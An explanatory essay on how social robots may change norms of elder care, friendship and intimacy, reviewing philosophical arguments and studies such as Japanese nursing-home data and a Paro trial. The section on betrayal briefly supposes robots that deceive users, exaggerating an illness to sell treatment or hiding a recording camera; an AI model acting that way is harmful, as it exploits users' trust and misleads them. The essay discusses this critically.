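# Social robots and changing norms of care, friendship and intimacy

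## What are social robots, and how could they change moral norms?

Social robots are physical machines designed to interact with people as companions, carers or partners, and not only to carry out a task. Companies sell or propose them for care of older people, company and sex. People hold firm views about what they owe one another in these parts of life, for instance that grown children should check on their parents. Philosophers and robot researchers have argued since the 2000s about whether social robots change those expectations, and whether such a change would be a loss.

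A robot is usually defined as a machine with a body, sensors that take in information about its surroundings, and motors or other actuators that let it respond. *Social Robots and Society* (Nyholm et al., 2023) adds that a social robot can also interact with human beings "in interpersonal ways". A robotic vacuum cleaner is therefore a robot but not a social one. A chatbot on a phone can hold a conversation, but it isn't a robot because it has no body. Social robots don't have to look human. Paro, one of the best known, looks like a furry baby seal and responds to touch. All social robots draw on anthropomorphism, the human tendency to attribute human qualities to things that lack them. Children do this with teddy bears, and a body, a voice and gestures make the tendency stronger.

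### What the machines can do in 2026

A care robot assists, monitors or provides company for someone who needs care. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes one being tested in New Hampshire, in the home of Brian Marquis, who is 59 and has dementia and a brain injury from a car crash, and his wife Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair. Several times a day, a wheeled robot called Stretch 4 rolls out of their hallway to play an exercise video on the screen that serves as its face, or to prompt him to eat lunch or drink water. Momotaz Begum, who heads the university laboratory running the trial, had asked older adults in memory care units what they would like at home. Many preferred something like a pet, and Stretch reminded them of a coat hanger, but Begum found over time that its looks did not matter.

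ElliQ, a swivelling tabletop companion robot for older adults, offers conversation but does no physical work. Its maker, Intuition Robotics (2026), reported in July that it had won reimbursement across Washington State. Begum thinks such robots do too little, because a human carer "does way more than social companionship".

A sex robot is a human-like robot made for sexual use, usually with some ability to move or converse. In *中国AI情趣娃娃，成了全球抢手货*, the journalist 余 (2026) describes what language models added to the talking dolls sold by WMDoll, a company in southern China. In 2021 the company put a smart-speaker chip into a doll. In December 2024 it began connecting its dolls to large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which generates replies from patterns in vast amounts of text. The dolls could then draw on earlier conversations. A 2025 series offers eight personalities.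 The doll costs $1,500 to $2,000 and conversation another $100 to $200 a month, and an owner who stops paying loses the stored history.

Robots' bodies have advanced less than their conversation. Evas Doll, another manufacturer, sells motorised legs that move on a spoken command, but they are available on only two models and work only while plugged in, according to *Evas Doll Gives Its Sex Dolls Voice-Controlled Robot Legs* (SEXTECHGUIDE, 2026). In June, the Chinese robot maker UBTech launched its human-like U1 companions with a language model it built for emotional conversation. *第一批性爱机器人，满足了谁？* (三伏, 2026) reports that the top versions cost 880,000 yuan or more, yet do no housework, run for two to four hours on a charge and moved with visible jerks at the launch. UBTech nonetheless had more than 13,000 orders for the series before the launch. The American firm RealDoll has announced robots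 at about $22,000 that share one AI memory between the doll, an app and handheld toys, according to *RealDoll's New AI Sex Robots Have Memory and Boundaries* (SEXTECHGUIDE, 2026). But *RealDoll's Logan* (SEXTECHGUIDE, 2026) reports that the firm's newest male doll, at $6,999, neither talks nor connects to anything. Conversation has thus become inexpensive and fairly convincing, while washing, lifting and dressing someone remain human work in most homes.

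Ageing populations drive much of the interest in care robots. ABC News reports that the oldest American baby boomers turn 80 in 2026, and that low wages, high turnover and heavy workloads leave the United States short of home care aides. Brenda Marquis first looked into robots because she could not find enough people to help.

### Technomoral change

Technomoral change is a change in people's moral beliefs and practices that a technology helps to bring about. In *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, the Dutch philosopher Swierstra (2013) observes that most morality is routine. People keep promises and refrain from killing without deliberating about it. He reserves the word "ethics" for the conscious reflection that starts when a routine stops working. New technology can disrupt a routine and make people argue about the norm behind it, and sometimes they arrive at a new routine that they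 again follow without thinking. For example, when Swierstra was young, a good host offered guests a cigarette. X-rays and computer statistics then linked smoking to cancer, and the same offer would now shock people.

Technology can also create duties by giving people new abilities. Philosophers have long held that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Swierstra adds that "can" sometimes implies "ought". Someone who learns to swim, for example, may acquire a duty to rescue. Once a test or device exists, declining to use it becomes a choice, and others may ask for a justification.

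He pictures morality as a force field in which many values pull at once. In his view, a technology makes some values pull harder and others less hard, or makes them pull on more people, rather than simply creating or erasing norms. A robot is therefore more likely to weaken a norm such as filial duty than to abolish it. Everyone would still recognize the duty, but they would more often put work or convenience first.

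Swierstra's account leaves open by which routes a technology gets at a norm. Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, set out six, without claiming that the list is complete or that any one route matters most:

1. Technology adds options, and occasionally removes them. Mechanical ventilators let doctors keep a body alive after the brain had ceased to function, and so raised the question of whether they might take organs from it.
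2. It changes the costs of decisions, where "cost" covers effort, money, risk and other people's disapproval. Anonymous commenting makes it cheap to insult someone, and politeness online has suffered.
3. It enables new relationships, with distant people and, more controversially, with machines.
4. It changes burdens and expectations within relationships. Email on phones led employers to expect quick replies, and some countries then passed laws against out-of-hours messages.
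5. It shifts power. Once American car buyers could compare prices online and hang up on a salesman, salesmen became more honest.
6. It changes perception, through new information or new mental models. Ultrasound presented the foetus to its parents as a separate being and a possible patient.

Contraception is their main example of a norm that changed because a behaviour became less risky. Sex outside marriage was taboo partly because it could lead to an unwanted pregnancy. Effective contraception cut that risk, on some estimates, from upwards of 85% a year to less than 5%. The benefits of sex had not changed, so many more people decided that sex outside marriage was worth the risk. The practice spread and most of the shame disappeared. Some people who followed the new norm still had children, because they used no contraception or it failed. As births outside marriage became more common, the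 stigma on them also faded, an effect that nobody had planned.

Swierstra tells the same story about the pill in the Netherlands but adds complications. Many Dutch people kept to the morals of the 1950s, while others had been sexual libertarians long before the pill arrived. Within a patriarchal marriage, the pill could even weaken a woman's position, because she could no longer refuse sex by pointing to the risk of pregnancy. So when a technology reduces the drawbacks of a behaviour, it puts pressure on the norms around that behaviour but doesn't determine what they become. The case was also reconstructed after the fact, and the women's movement was changing sexual morals in the same period. Danaher and Sætra are careful not to treat technology as the decisive cause.

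### An illustration: the father, the daughter and the robot

The following case is an invented illustration. Swierstra recommends using such scenarios to think about moral effects before they occur.

A daughter visits her widowed father every Sunday. She has a job and children, and the drive takes an hour each way. One winter she buys him a companion robot that chats with him, reminds him about his pills and sends a short report to her phone each evening.

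At first the robot only adds an option. Until now she could either visit her father or leave him alone all day, and leaving him alone was not respectable. Now she can stay at home and he will still have something to talk to. That makes it easier to miss a Sunday. She feels less guilty and he seems less bored, so she misses one in February and two in March. Danaher and Sætra suggest that technologies may tend to reduce the drawbacks people notice at once while increasing others that show up later. If her father is slowly losing the habit of talking to people, the evening report may not show it.

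Meanwhile he has a new relationship, or something that feels to him like one. He says good morning to the machine. If its maker charges by the month, as WMDoll does for its dolls, she may feel that cancelling the subscription would take a friend away from him.

Expectations then change. He stops laying the table for two on Sundays, and her brother no longer asks whether she visited. Her visits become a treat rather than an obligation. Power also shifts, in both directions. She chooses the settings and reads reports about him, while he gets none about her, and his loneliness, once his strongest claim on her time, counts for less. But he also depends less on her goodwill. Finally, her perception of company may change. After a year of reports ("talked for 50 minutes, took both tablets"), she may come to think of it as something he needs a certain amount of, from any source.

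This would be a private arrangement in one family, but if a great many families did it, the meaning of neglect might shift. Neighbours who would once have been shocked by two months without a visit might ask only whether the robot was working. A son who visits every fortnight but refuses to buy a robot might begin to look careless.

The mechanisms don't guarantee this outcome. Danaher and Sætra report a dispute about whether washing machines freed women to work outside the home or raised the standard of cleanliness until laundry took as long as before. The robot could likewise raise the standard of filial care. A daughter who learns from it every evening whether her father ate lunch can no longer say she didn't know, and she may have to act when he didn't eat.

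The outcome depends partly on the words people use. In *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a friendly reply to Danaher and Sætra, Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025) argue that concepts shape how a technology affects morality. Once ventilators were in use, for example, doctors needed the new concept of "brain death" to determine what they were permitted and forbidden to do. Concepts can also slow moral change when people insist that an old word keeps its old limits. Both of the paper's main cases come from medicine, but the idea applies easily to social robots. If people come to call the robot's conversation "care", the daughter has arranged daily care for her father, but if the word still means something one person does for another, he has a pastime and she has stopped visiting. The meaning of "friend" could also widen or stay as it is. Manufacturers have a commercial interest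 in the looser usage. WMDoll, for example, presents its own humanoid as an "emotional robot", according to 三伏.

### Describing a change and judging it

Danaher and Sætra limit their claims to social morality, meaning what people believe and do about right and wrong. They take no position on what is actually right, or on whether that can change. This distinction matters because people who argue about robots easily move from saying "the norm changed" to saying "the norm got worse", and the two claims need different support.

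To show that the norm about visiting had changed, researchers would need evidence of what people believe and how they react, not just a fall in visits. If daughters visit less but feel ashamed of it and are criticised by relatives, the norm is intact and people are breaking it more often. Hopster and colleagues find it plausible that a change in behaviour alone is not yet a moral change, and that concepts such as "duty" or "permissible" must come to apply differently. Surveys over time, or records of what social workers treat as neglect, could provide evidence of such a change. To attribute it to robots, researchers would also have to rule out other causes, such as longer working hours and children living further away.

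None of that evidence could show that the change was for the worse, because that depends on what children owe their parents. If their duty is to keep a parent from being lonely, measurements of loneliness are relevant, and providing the robot might fulfil it. But if a parent is entitled to the attention of people who love him, he could be cheerful and still be wronged. People who hold these two views could agree on every fact about visits, moods and opinions and still disagree about whether the change was bad, much as people who agree about what the pill did to sexual morals still disagree about whether it was liberation or decline.

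Swierstra warns that enthusiasts and critics alike usually judge a new technology by current morality, which may itself be changing. A critic who says only that robots would make people accept fewer visits has described a change and assumed that the present standard is right. Swierstra holds that moral change need not be decay and can be an improvement, for instance when people begin to take account of someone they had overlooked. That is surely correct in general, but it doesn't count in favour of any particular change.

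### Which norms are at stake

In *Artefacts of Change*, the philosopher Friedman (2025) groups the norms that robots might unsettle by whether they concern our relationships with technology, with ourselves or with other people. She writes about humanoid robots because people respond most strongly, in social terms, to robots that both look and behave like humans. Much of her scheme also applies to ElliQ and Paro.

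People have usually treated technology as a tool that they can use up or throw away as they please. Someone who feels bad about hitting a robot has begun to treat it as more than a tool, and a debate has followed about whether robots deserve legal protection. Social robots may also change how people see themselves. A machine that looks and talks like a person may lead people to look for what still sets humans apart, or to think of themselves as a kind of machine. Sætra calls the second response "robotomorphy". It is the most speculative part of the scheme, and Friedman supports it mainly by analogy with scientists who studied rats and then applied their findings to humans.

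Most of the debate is about relations with other people, and Friedman separates two worries about them. The first is that people with robots for company might seek each other out less. Robert and Linda Sparrow and Amanda and Noel Sharkey raised this fear about the care of older people, while John Danaher defends friendship with robots. The second is that robots might change how people behave when they do meet. Someone used to a partner that never objects could lose patience with people who do, and cruelty to robots might make people crueller to each other, a possibility that Kate Darling and several writers on sex robots take seriously. For the first worry, Friedman cites Japanese men who prefer a "virtual girlfriend" to a human one. This is weak evidence about robots, because these girlfriends have no bodies and the account she quotes also mentions twenty years of economic stagnation. Friedman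 claims only that such changes are possible, and she leaves open whether they would be bad on balance.

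## Do care robots improve or impoverish the care of older people?

The daughter in the illustration chose a robot for a father who still lived at home, but many frail older people depend on paid staff, and a manager decides how much of the staff's time they get. The philosopher Robert Sparrow and the aged-care consultant Linda Sparrow wrote *In the hands of machines?* (2006) with these people in mind. They predicted that robots would leave older people with less human company. They also argued that it is wrong to offer someone a robot as a companion, even if it makes them happy. Researchers can use staffing records to test the prediction, but readers must judge the moral argument mostly on its reasoning.

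### Will robots replace human carers?

The Sparrows expected managers to use robots to look after the same residents with fewer staff, whatever the designers intended. In Australian homes for people with high care needs, staff accounted for 75–80% of operating costs, and managers had few ways to raise more income. The Sparrows have no objection to robots that supplement care by letting the same staff do more for each resident.

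If robots took over the physical work, residents would also lose company, because the two usually come together. The people who wash, lift and feed a frail woman may be the only people she regularly talks to, and in institutions the cleaners often provide much of the human contact. When she tells a cleaner where to put her photographs, another person takes her wishes seriously. A robot could put them in the right place without giving her that recognition. The Sparrows therefore objected even to cleaning robots, because they thought it indefensible to reduce contact that is already so scarce. Amanda and Noel Sharkey share this worry in *Granny and the robots* (2012) and cite evidence about health, including a five-year study of 823 older people in Chicago in which the lonelier ones were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease. That doesn't prove that loneliness causes the disease, because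 people may also withdraw in its early stages.

The Sparrows predicted that managers would replace care workers with robots to cut costs, but they also doubted that robots would save money, because care workers earn so little. A manager has no financial reason to buy a robot that costs more than a worker, so the prediction applies only once robots become cheap.

Tony Prescott, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, objected in *Sunny uplands or slippery slopes?* (2013) that the warning that care robots will isolate older people is a slippery-slope argument, and that nobody had shown how likely each step was. He imagines a forest in which every falling tree has a 90% chance of knocking down a neighbour. On average only ten trees fall, not most of the forest as one might expect. For older people to end up isolated, robots would have to work unsupervised, and carers freed from chores would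 have to spend none of the saved time talking with the people they look after. Older people would also have to make no effort to find company elsewhere, and governments would have to ignore a growing group of voters.

This is a good reply to the Sparrows' picture of a home where machines do all the washing, feeding and entertaining. It is weaker against their more modest claim that some residents will lose some of the little human contact they have, which happens even when a home only replaces a cleaner with a robot.

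Japan adopted care robots early, and economists have used its nursing homes to test the prediction. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) analysed 857 homes that answered a national survey in 2017, of which 26% had at least one robot. Homes that struggle to hire may be the ones that buy robots, which could distort a simple comparison of homes with and without them. The researchers therefore compared prefectures, some of which planned to subsidise far more robots per home than others, apparently for reasons unrelated to local staffing. They estimated that adopting robots raised the number of care workers by 28% and of nurses by 39%. Homes with robots were also less likely to report trouble keeping staff.

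Stanford (2026), Karen Eggleston's university, presented the findings as a sign that robots can complement caregivers rather than replace them. The headcounts support this, but the whole increase in staff came from non-regular workers, who often work part-time on flexible contracts, and the survey didn't record hours. If a home replaces one full-time carer with two part-timers, it employs more people, but its residents may get no more care. Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka acknowledge that total care time per resident could have risen or fallen. In an earlier version of the paper, they also found that robots lowered the monthly wages of regular nurses, which they took as a sign of lighter work.

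In a Japanese government survey that Eggleston and colleagues cite, 32% of workers who had used monitoring robots said the robots reduced their visits to residents' rooms. This is a relief for tired staff, and the Sparrows themselves allowed that some people find such visits intrusive. But fewer visits may also mean less human contact, because a carer who looks in on someone may stop to talk.

Japan was also an unlikely place for the prediction to come true. All the homes were non-profit, the government set their prices, and care workers were hard to find. A for-profit chain with plenty of cheap labour might behave differently. Only 2.8% of the homes had robots meant for communication. Lifting aids and monitors that detect when someone has fallen or left their bed were much more common, so the results are weak evidence about social robots in particular.

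Later surveys, from 2020 and 2022, had similar results. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2025), in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, found that as robots took over more tasks, staff moved their effort towards "human touch" work. Homes with more robots used restraints less and had fewer pressure ulcers. The link with staffing was small. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the economists reported that doubling a home's monitoring robots was associated with about 1.2 extra carers or nurses. They also found more falls in homes with robots that help residents move about. These are correlations, and well-run homes may buy more robots, although the researchers adjusted for management practices.

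James Wright's fieldwork is less encouraging. He spent seven months in a Japanese care home that tried out a lifting robot called Hug, the seal Paro and the humanoid Pepper. In *Relatives and Robots*, a conversation published by AAGE, an association of anthropologists who study ageing, he says the attempts failed. The robots raised the home's costs and gave staff more work, partly because staff had to look after the machines too. This was a single home, but it shows that a robot can fail both to replace carers and to help them. The New Hampshire trial of Stretch 4 is closer to a clear case of a robot supplementing care, because Brenda Marquis could not find enough human helpers.

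### Dependence, privacy and control

Reduced human contact is one of six concerns the Sharkeys raise. A robot that lifts a woman without asking may make her feel like an object. A mobile camera may catch her undressed, and if she has dementia she may forget it is there. A robot can protect her by stopping her from climbing on a chair, but if it locks the front door it comes close to imprisoning her. Companion robots may deceive or infantilise her. If she controls the robot herself, someone must decide how far it should obey her and who is responsible for injuries.

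Unlike the Sparrows, they give considerable weight to what robots might spare people. They quote a British parliamentary report in which a woman visits her husband in hospital and finds him almost in tears because he has been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half. The nurse tells her not to worry, because staff would have changed the sheets. A robot wheelchair that came when he called and took him to the toilet would have spared him this. Some people might also prefer a machine to a stranger when they need help washing or using the toilet. The Sparrows compare robots with attentive human care, which many older people do not get.

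How much control the person keeps depends on the design. The Sharkeys describe an automated flat with no robots, which engineers adapted for a man with dementia after long consultation with his daughter and care workers. It turned off the taps and cooker if he left them on, but he could override it. If he went to the front door at night, he heard a recording of his daughter encouraging him to go back to bed, and the system alerted staff only if he went out. His sleep and continence improved. The Sharkeys conclude that care robots need guidelines, and ideally laws. These might limit how long staff can leave someone alone with a robot, or require the robot to ask before moving them.

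In later work on dignity, Amanda Sharkey judges robots by what they enable an older person to do and be. By this standard, a robot adds to someone's dignity if it gets them to a friend's house and reduces it if it cuts them off from other people. A lifting robot could have either effect on dignity, depending on whether the older person or the staff decide when to use it.

### Is comfort from a robot a deception?

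The Sparrows have a further objection that would apply even if robots took no hours from human carers. They argue that gestures of comfort, such as taking a hand or shedding tears, make sense between creatures who can suffer and die. A robot doesn't share those frailties, so it can at most imitate care. Anyone who feels cared for by a robot must therefore believe something false about it, consciously or not.

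Most people, however, want real love and friendship, and would not be satisfied with merely believing they had them. The Sparrows borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick about a machine that could give people a lifetime of wonderful but illusory experiences. Most of us would refuse to plug in. By the same reasoning, the woman with the robot is happier but no better off. She may even be worse off, because people who misunderstand their situation cannot get what they really want. Anyone who gives her the robot intending it to deceive her treats her as an object to manage, even if they want to make her happy. The Sparrows accept that someone could enjoy a robot without illusions, but they think this pleasure would be slight, like that of an interesting view from the window.

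The argument's weakest step is inferring that people who take comfort in a robot must hold a false belief about it. The Sharkeys point out that people can know a thing is inanimate and still choose to treat it as alive, much as an audience goes along with a play. They cite an experiment by Sherry Turkle and colleagues, who showed children the machinery inside two robots at MIT. The children still thought of the robots as possible friends.

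Some of the benefits don't depend on what people believe about the robot. An 84-year-old man who had suffered a stroke talked much more with his children once he had a robot dog, because it gave them something to talk about. When researchers introduced Paro to a group of care-home residents, the residents talked to each other more and did less "backbiting".

The Sparrows could reply that someone who plays along is still deluded at some level, because the Sparrows' idea of delusion includes unconscious reactions as well as beliefs. But the same argument seems to apply to novels. Readers who cry over a novel also react as if the characters were real, and nobody thinks the novelist has wronged them.

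Playing along is harder for a person with dementia, who may not remember from one minute to the next that the seal is a machine. Amanda Sharkey has suggested that relatives may see the older person as humiliated even when she is enjoying herself (cited in Bradwell, Winnington and colleagues, 2020, *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people*). In later work on deception, the Sharkeys argue that a robot can deceive people even if nobody intends it to, because its appearance and behaviour may be enough to create a false belief. They hold that this is wrong when it does harm, for instance when families trust a lifelike robot with someone who needs a person, so their judgement depends heavily on what robots actually do for people. The Sparrows, by contrast, consider intending to deceive wrong in itself.

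### What a robot seal adds to a stuffed one

Many early trials of robot pets reported benefits, but the Sharkeys warn that the results depend on what the robot is compared with. In one study, nursing-home residents became less lonely when either a robot dog or a living one visited them, while the control group got no visits. They observe that a person in solitary confinement might also benefit from a robot, but would benefit far more from friendly company. A fairer trial would compare the robot with a visitor who sat and chatted. The Sharkeys also suspect that the novelty wears off. The director of one Japanese home said that residents had lost interest in a talking robot after about a month.

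*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) partly met these objections. The researchers enrolled 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes and randomly assigned each home to one of three groups. In the first group, residents spent 15 minutes with Paro three afternoons a week for ten weeks. In the second, they got the same seal with its robotics switched off, and in the third, they had only their usual care. An assistant handed over the seal and then left, so that any effect would come from the seal and not from human company. The researchers filmed the residents and coded their behaviour.

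After ten weeks, residents looked at the working Paro considerably more than others did at the switched-off one (by 0.61 standard deviations) and talked to it slightly more (by 0.29). On the videos, residents with the working Paro also showed slightly more pleasure (0.20) and slightly less agitation (0.12) than those receiving usual care, but it did no better than the switched-off one on either measure. Care staff's ratings of agitation did not differ between any of the groups, though many staff did not complete them. In the first week the working Paro had given clearly more pleasure than the switched-off one, but this advantage was no longer clear by the fifth. There was little sign of lasting benefit five weeks after the sessions ended. A few residents became angry, for example when someone took Paro away.

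Moyle and colleagues concluded that a soft toy may be adequate when money is short, and that Paro should not replace staff time. The working seal calmed residents no more than the switched-off one did, which suggests that Paro's lifelike responses did not soothe them through deception. Holding something soft may have been enough. However, some residents may have taken the switched-off seal for a live animal too, since their average score on a cognitive test was only about 7 out of 30. No group got 15 minutes with a person, so the study lacks the comparison that the Sharkeys most wanted.

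In a more recent trial, *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, some residents of six Japanese group homes spent an hour with Paro once a week and others three times a week, for a month. The researchers left out an untreated group because they considered Paro's effectiveness well supported. The trial can show whether more time with Paro is better than less, but not whether residents would have done as well with a toy or a visitor.

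### What carers stand to lose

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that robots could also harm the people who give care. Someone who looks after a frail parent learns patience and empathy, and learns that everyone eventually depends on others. People develop these qualities through practice, so they may lose the chance to do so if machines take over the caring. The daughter in the illustration might free up her Sundays but become worse at noticing when someone needs her. Vallor does not think that people should do all the caring themselves. Exhausted carers often become resentful, and a robot that took over the heaviest work might help them to go on caring.

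The evidence here is indirect. In the care home Wright studied, robots took some of the skill out of the work, while Lee and colleagues found staff moving towards tasks that need a human touch. Much depends on which tasks the robot takes over, because Vallor's worry applies to a nurse who gets out of practice at listening to a confused and frightened man, but not to one who gets out of practice at lifting.

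Respess (2026) argues in *Care Norms and Carebots* that carers have no fixed recipe for good care. They work out what it requires within particular relationships, by asking, responding and taking responsibility for the other person. On this account, robots could at best join as apprentices, and human carers have no duty to train their possible replacements. If this is right, a home that relied mostly on robots would have fewer people able to notice that its standards had slipped.

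Katharina Bauer and Julia Hermann accept that care robots will unsettle moral practices and ask how carers can cope. They propose "technomoral resilience", which Hermann explains in *The Need for Technomoral Resilience*, a post on the blog Justice Everywhere. A person is resilient in this sense if they can get through moral disturbances caused by technology without losing their identity as a moral agent. A practice such as nursing is resilient if it can stabilise in a modified form after a disruption.

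Hermann gives the example of a nurse whose employer introduces a lifting robot. The nurse is willing to use it but remains critical. She tries it on one task, watches how this affects the patient and their relationship, and changes the task if necessary. She and her colleagues and patients work out who is now responsible for what. Bauer and Hermann think education can prepare people for this by training moral imagination and critical reflection, for instance with stories or video games about future nursing homes.

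They add that care workers need better pay and that resilience can't substitute for it. The nurse in the example also needs time, and an employer who lets her reject the robot if the experiment goes badly. A return to stability doesn't guarantee a good result either. Staff on a ward might adjust smoothly to seeing residents half as often and come to regard this as normal. Critical reflection is supposed to prevent that, but habit and a tight budget work against it.

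### Would older people choose robot care?

The Sparrows proposed putting the question to older people themselves through a deliberative poll, in which a representative sample of a community meets for an extended period and questions experts, including critics, before voting. The options should include more expensive human care, shorter visits from human carers, and spending the research money on solutions that rely on people, not just a robot or no carer at all. The Sparrows thought it highly unlikely that older people would endorse most of the proposed uses, and they challenged roboticists to test this by running the poll.

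Researchers have since consulted older people on a smaller scale. In a study cited by Bradwell and colleagues, Pino and colleagues used a survey and focus group with 25 older people and informal carers, who discussed stigma, privacy, dignity, high prices and the replacement of human carers. Momotaz Begum also talked with people in memory care units before the Stretch trial. Neither exercise was a deliberative poll, which needs a representative sample and has to compare robots with other ways of spending the money.

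In 2018, Bradwell and colleagues surveyed 67 exhibition visitors who had handled four robot pets and toys. In response to an open question, 60% reported no ethical concerns, while only 10% mentioned reduced human contact and 6% deception. When the researchers offered a list of concerns, the visitors worried most that poorer people could not afford the devices. However, the visitors' average age was 28, so they were potential buyers, and 58% said they would get a device for an older relative. They had not heard from critics of the technology, and people who visit an exhibition about technology and relationships may be unusually open to such devices.

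Larger surveys suggest both opposition to care robots and willingness to use them. In a 2012 Eurobarometer poll that Prescott cites, 60% of respondents agreed that robots should be banned from the care of children, older people and disabled people, while only 7% wanted to ban military robots. In 2015, the Japanese government aimed to raise the share of people who wanted to use robots in providing care from 60% to 80%, according to Eggleston and colleagues. The respondents lived in different countries and answered different questions, so comparing these figures can't show whether attitudes have changed.

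If informed older people voted for robot companions, the charge of disrespect would be much weaker for those who had agreed. It would be less clear what the vote meant for a woman with dementia who never took part, unless she had consented while she still could. The Sparrows refuse to offer a choice between a robot and nobody. This avoids mistaking the effects of a staff shortage for a preference, but the drawback is that people like Brenda Marquis already face something close to that choice.

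## Can a robot be a friend, and would it crowd out human friends?

Makers of companion robots often call them friends, though someone who accepts a robot because they would otherwise be alone need not see it that way. The philosopher John Danaher has argued since 2017 that a robot can be a friend. His critics think that friendship requires something no machine has. Even if they are right, robots might take up time that people would otherwise spend with human friends, and researchers have begun to test this in trials.

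### Three kinds of friendship

In a 2017 essay for the IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, Danaher starts from a classification that goes back to Aristotle. In a utility friendship, people value what they gain from each other, such as access to a rich friend's money. In a pleasure friendship, they value the enjoyment, as regular tennis partners do. A virtue friendship rests on shared values and mutual good will, and it improves the character of both friends. Danaher takes four conditions for virtue friendship from the philosophical literature:

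- **Mutuality:** the friends share values, interests and concerns.
- **Authenticity:** they present themselves as they really are.
- **Equality:** neither looks down on the other.
- **Diversity:** they do many different things together.

Philosophers disagree about whether all four are essential, and many human friendships fall short of them.

Robots seem to fail all of these conditions for friendship. A robot with no inner life has no concerns to share, and its caring tone of voice is a trick by the manufacturer. It recognises faces and calculates better than people do but is worse at much else, so a person and a robot never feel like equals. It can also take part in only a few activities.

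Danaher replies, first, that future robots may meet the conditions for virtue friendship, and he thinks they are especially likely to become capable of a wider range of activities. Second, he argues that we can't look into our human friends' minds and judge them by what they consistently say and do, so a robot that behaved the same way would have an equal claim to be a friend. Third, even if robots can never be virtue friends, people can still have utility and pleasure friendships with them, which don't have to be mutual. American soldiers in Iraq gave a bomb-disposal robot called Boomer a funeral with a 21-gun salute because it had saved their lives many times. In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), Danaher defends the stronger claim that people can reasonably consider robots their virtue friends.

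He regards the point about lesser friendships as his most important reply, but he concedes a good deal in making it. A bicycle is also useful and gives pleasure, and nobody thinks that makes it a friend. Tennis partners may not care deeply about each other, but they are capable of it. The case for calling a robot a friend therefore depends mainly on the argument from behaviour.

### Ethical behaviourism

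Danaher calls the principle behind that argument ethical behaviourism. It holds that consistent behaviour is sufficient evidence for deciding the moral standing of a being or a relationship. In *Ethical Behaviourism and the Moral Risks of Human-Robot Relationships* (2021), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, he stresses that this is a claim about evidence, not about what minds are. Even if only a being with feelings can be a friend, he argues, the right behaviour would justify us in believing that a robot had feelings.

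In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher gives the example of his own partner, who can't feel his love for her and has to judge it by how he acts. He doesn't think facts about brains should override such evidence. Some people lack much of the usual brain tissue but behave like anyone else, and nobody doubts that their affection is real.

The test is fairly demanding. To show that it can see, a robot would need more than painted eyes. It would have to do things like follow people with its gaze and describe their clothes. Its affection would likewise have to show in many situations and fit with everything else it did. In 2017 Danaher thought no robot passed. Since then robots have come to converse much more convincingly, but their bodies still limit how much of a life they can share with anyone.

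Prvulovich (2025), in *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, objects that we have evidence besides behaviour. An audience knows an actor is acting, so it doesn't mistake his tears for grief, however good the performance. Likewise, we know roughly how language models work, and predicting the next word seems unlikely to produce feelings.

Danaher could answer that the actor stops crying when the play ends, so watching him for longer would show that he was pretending. This answer works less well for language models. A program trained on vast amounts of human writing would produce affectionate sentences whether or not it felt anything, so those sentences are weaker evidence of feeling than the same words from a person. Danaher holds that other kinds of evidence either depend on behavioural evidence or count for less. The first claim is plausible, since scientists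 learned which brain activity accompanies pain partly by asking people what hurt. But it doesn't follow that behaviour outweighs what we know about how a machine came to behave that way.

### When a robot betrays its user

Ethical behaviourism also changes what counts as deception. If a medical robot exaggerates an illness to sell treatment, Danaher would judge it as he would a dishonest doctor. If a robot shows affection, critics such as the Sparrows see deception because the robot has no feelings. Danaher usually disagrees, because he considers the behaviour the best available evidence of feeling. He worries much more about robots that conceal what they can do, for example by turning their eyes away while a hidden camera keeps recording.

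He calls this betrayal when it undermines a close relationship. He borrows the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between "thin" relations, such as a purchase, and "thick" ones, such as family and friendship, in which a shared history and a sense of belonging hold people together. Thick relations carry duties of loyalty. A company that sells a robot as a friend invites a thick relation and shouldn't be able to escape its duties by saying the product is only a machine. The company also can't claim the robot's loyalty for itself, because it is an outsider to the bond between the robot and its user.

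Danaher argues that people who consider all bonds with robots fake can't easily explain why a spying robot companion is worse than a spying phone. But they can answer that the companion is used to exploit trust, which is wrong even without real friendship. A con man who befriends a widow for her savings wrongs her more than a burglar does because he exploits her trust, although he was never her friend. The rule against hidden cameras in robot companions therefore doesn't depend on believing that robots can be friends.

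### What a friend needs to have

Sparrow and Sparrow argue that friends, and even pets, make demands that arise from needs of their own. These demands are often inconvenient, but they help make a relationship absorbing. Some robot pets sulk when their owners neglect them, which makes them more engaging, but buyers also want a companion that is less trouble than a dog and can be switched off. Designers therefore have to choose between a robot that people can pause whenever they like, which lacks the independence of a friend, and one that they can't pause, which loses much of its appeal.

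The Sparrows' 2006 claim that no robot could hold a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours is out of date, since Replika, a companion chatbot, has an estimated 25 million users. But the dilemma remains, because even if a manufacturer removed the off switch, the robot's sulking would still be a feature the manufacturer chose, not a sign that the robot needed anything. The Sparrows thus reject Danaher's claim that a convincing performance of mutuality is enough for friendship.

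Coggins (2025), in *Friends are not "electric" (characters)*, makes a similar objection about authenticity. Defenders of robot friendship often cite the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared everyday behaviour to acting, and point out that human friends also hide boredom and tell white lies. Coggins replies that people stop acting in one important respect when they make a friend. For example, a gay man who passes as straight at work tells a friend about his real life. A robot can't do this because it has lived through nothing and so has no biography to disclose.

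A robot could truthfully recall what happened in the kitchen last Tuesday, but Coggins would say that it recorded the events without experiencing them. Her argument therefore depends on robots having no consciousness, a question Danaher thinks only behaviour could settle. Her argument is stronger against a robot that invents a childhood, because anyone can check that it never had one. Such a robot would also fail Danaher's test of consistency.

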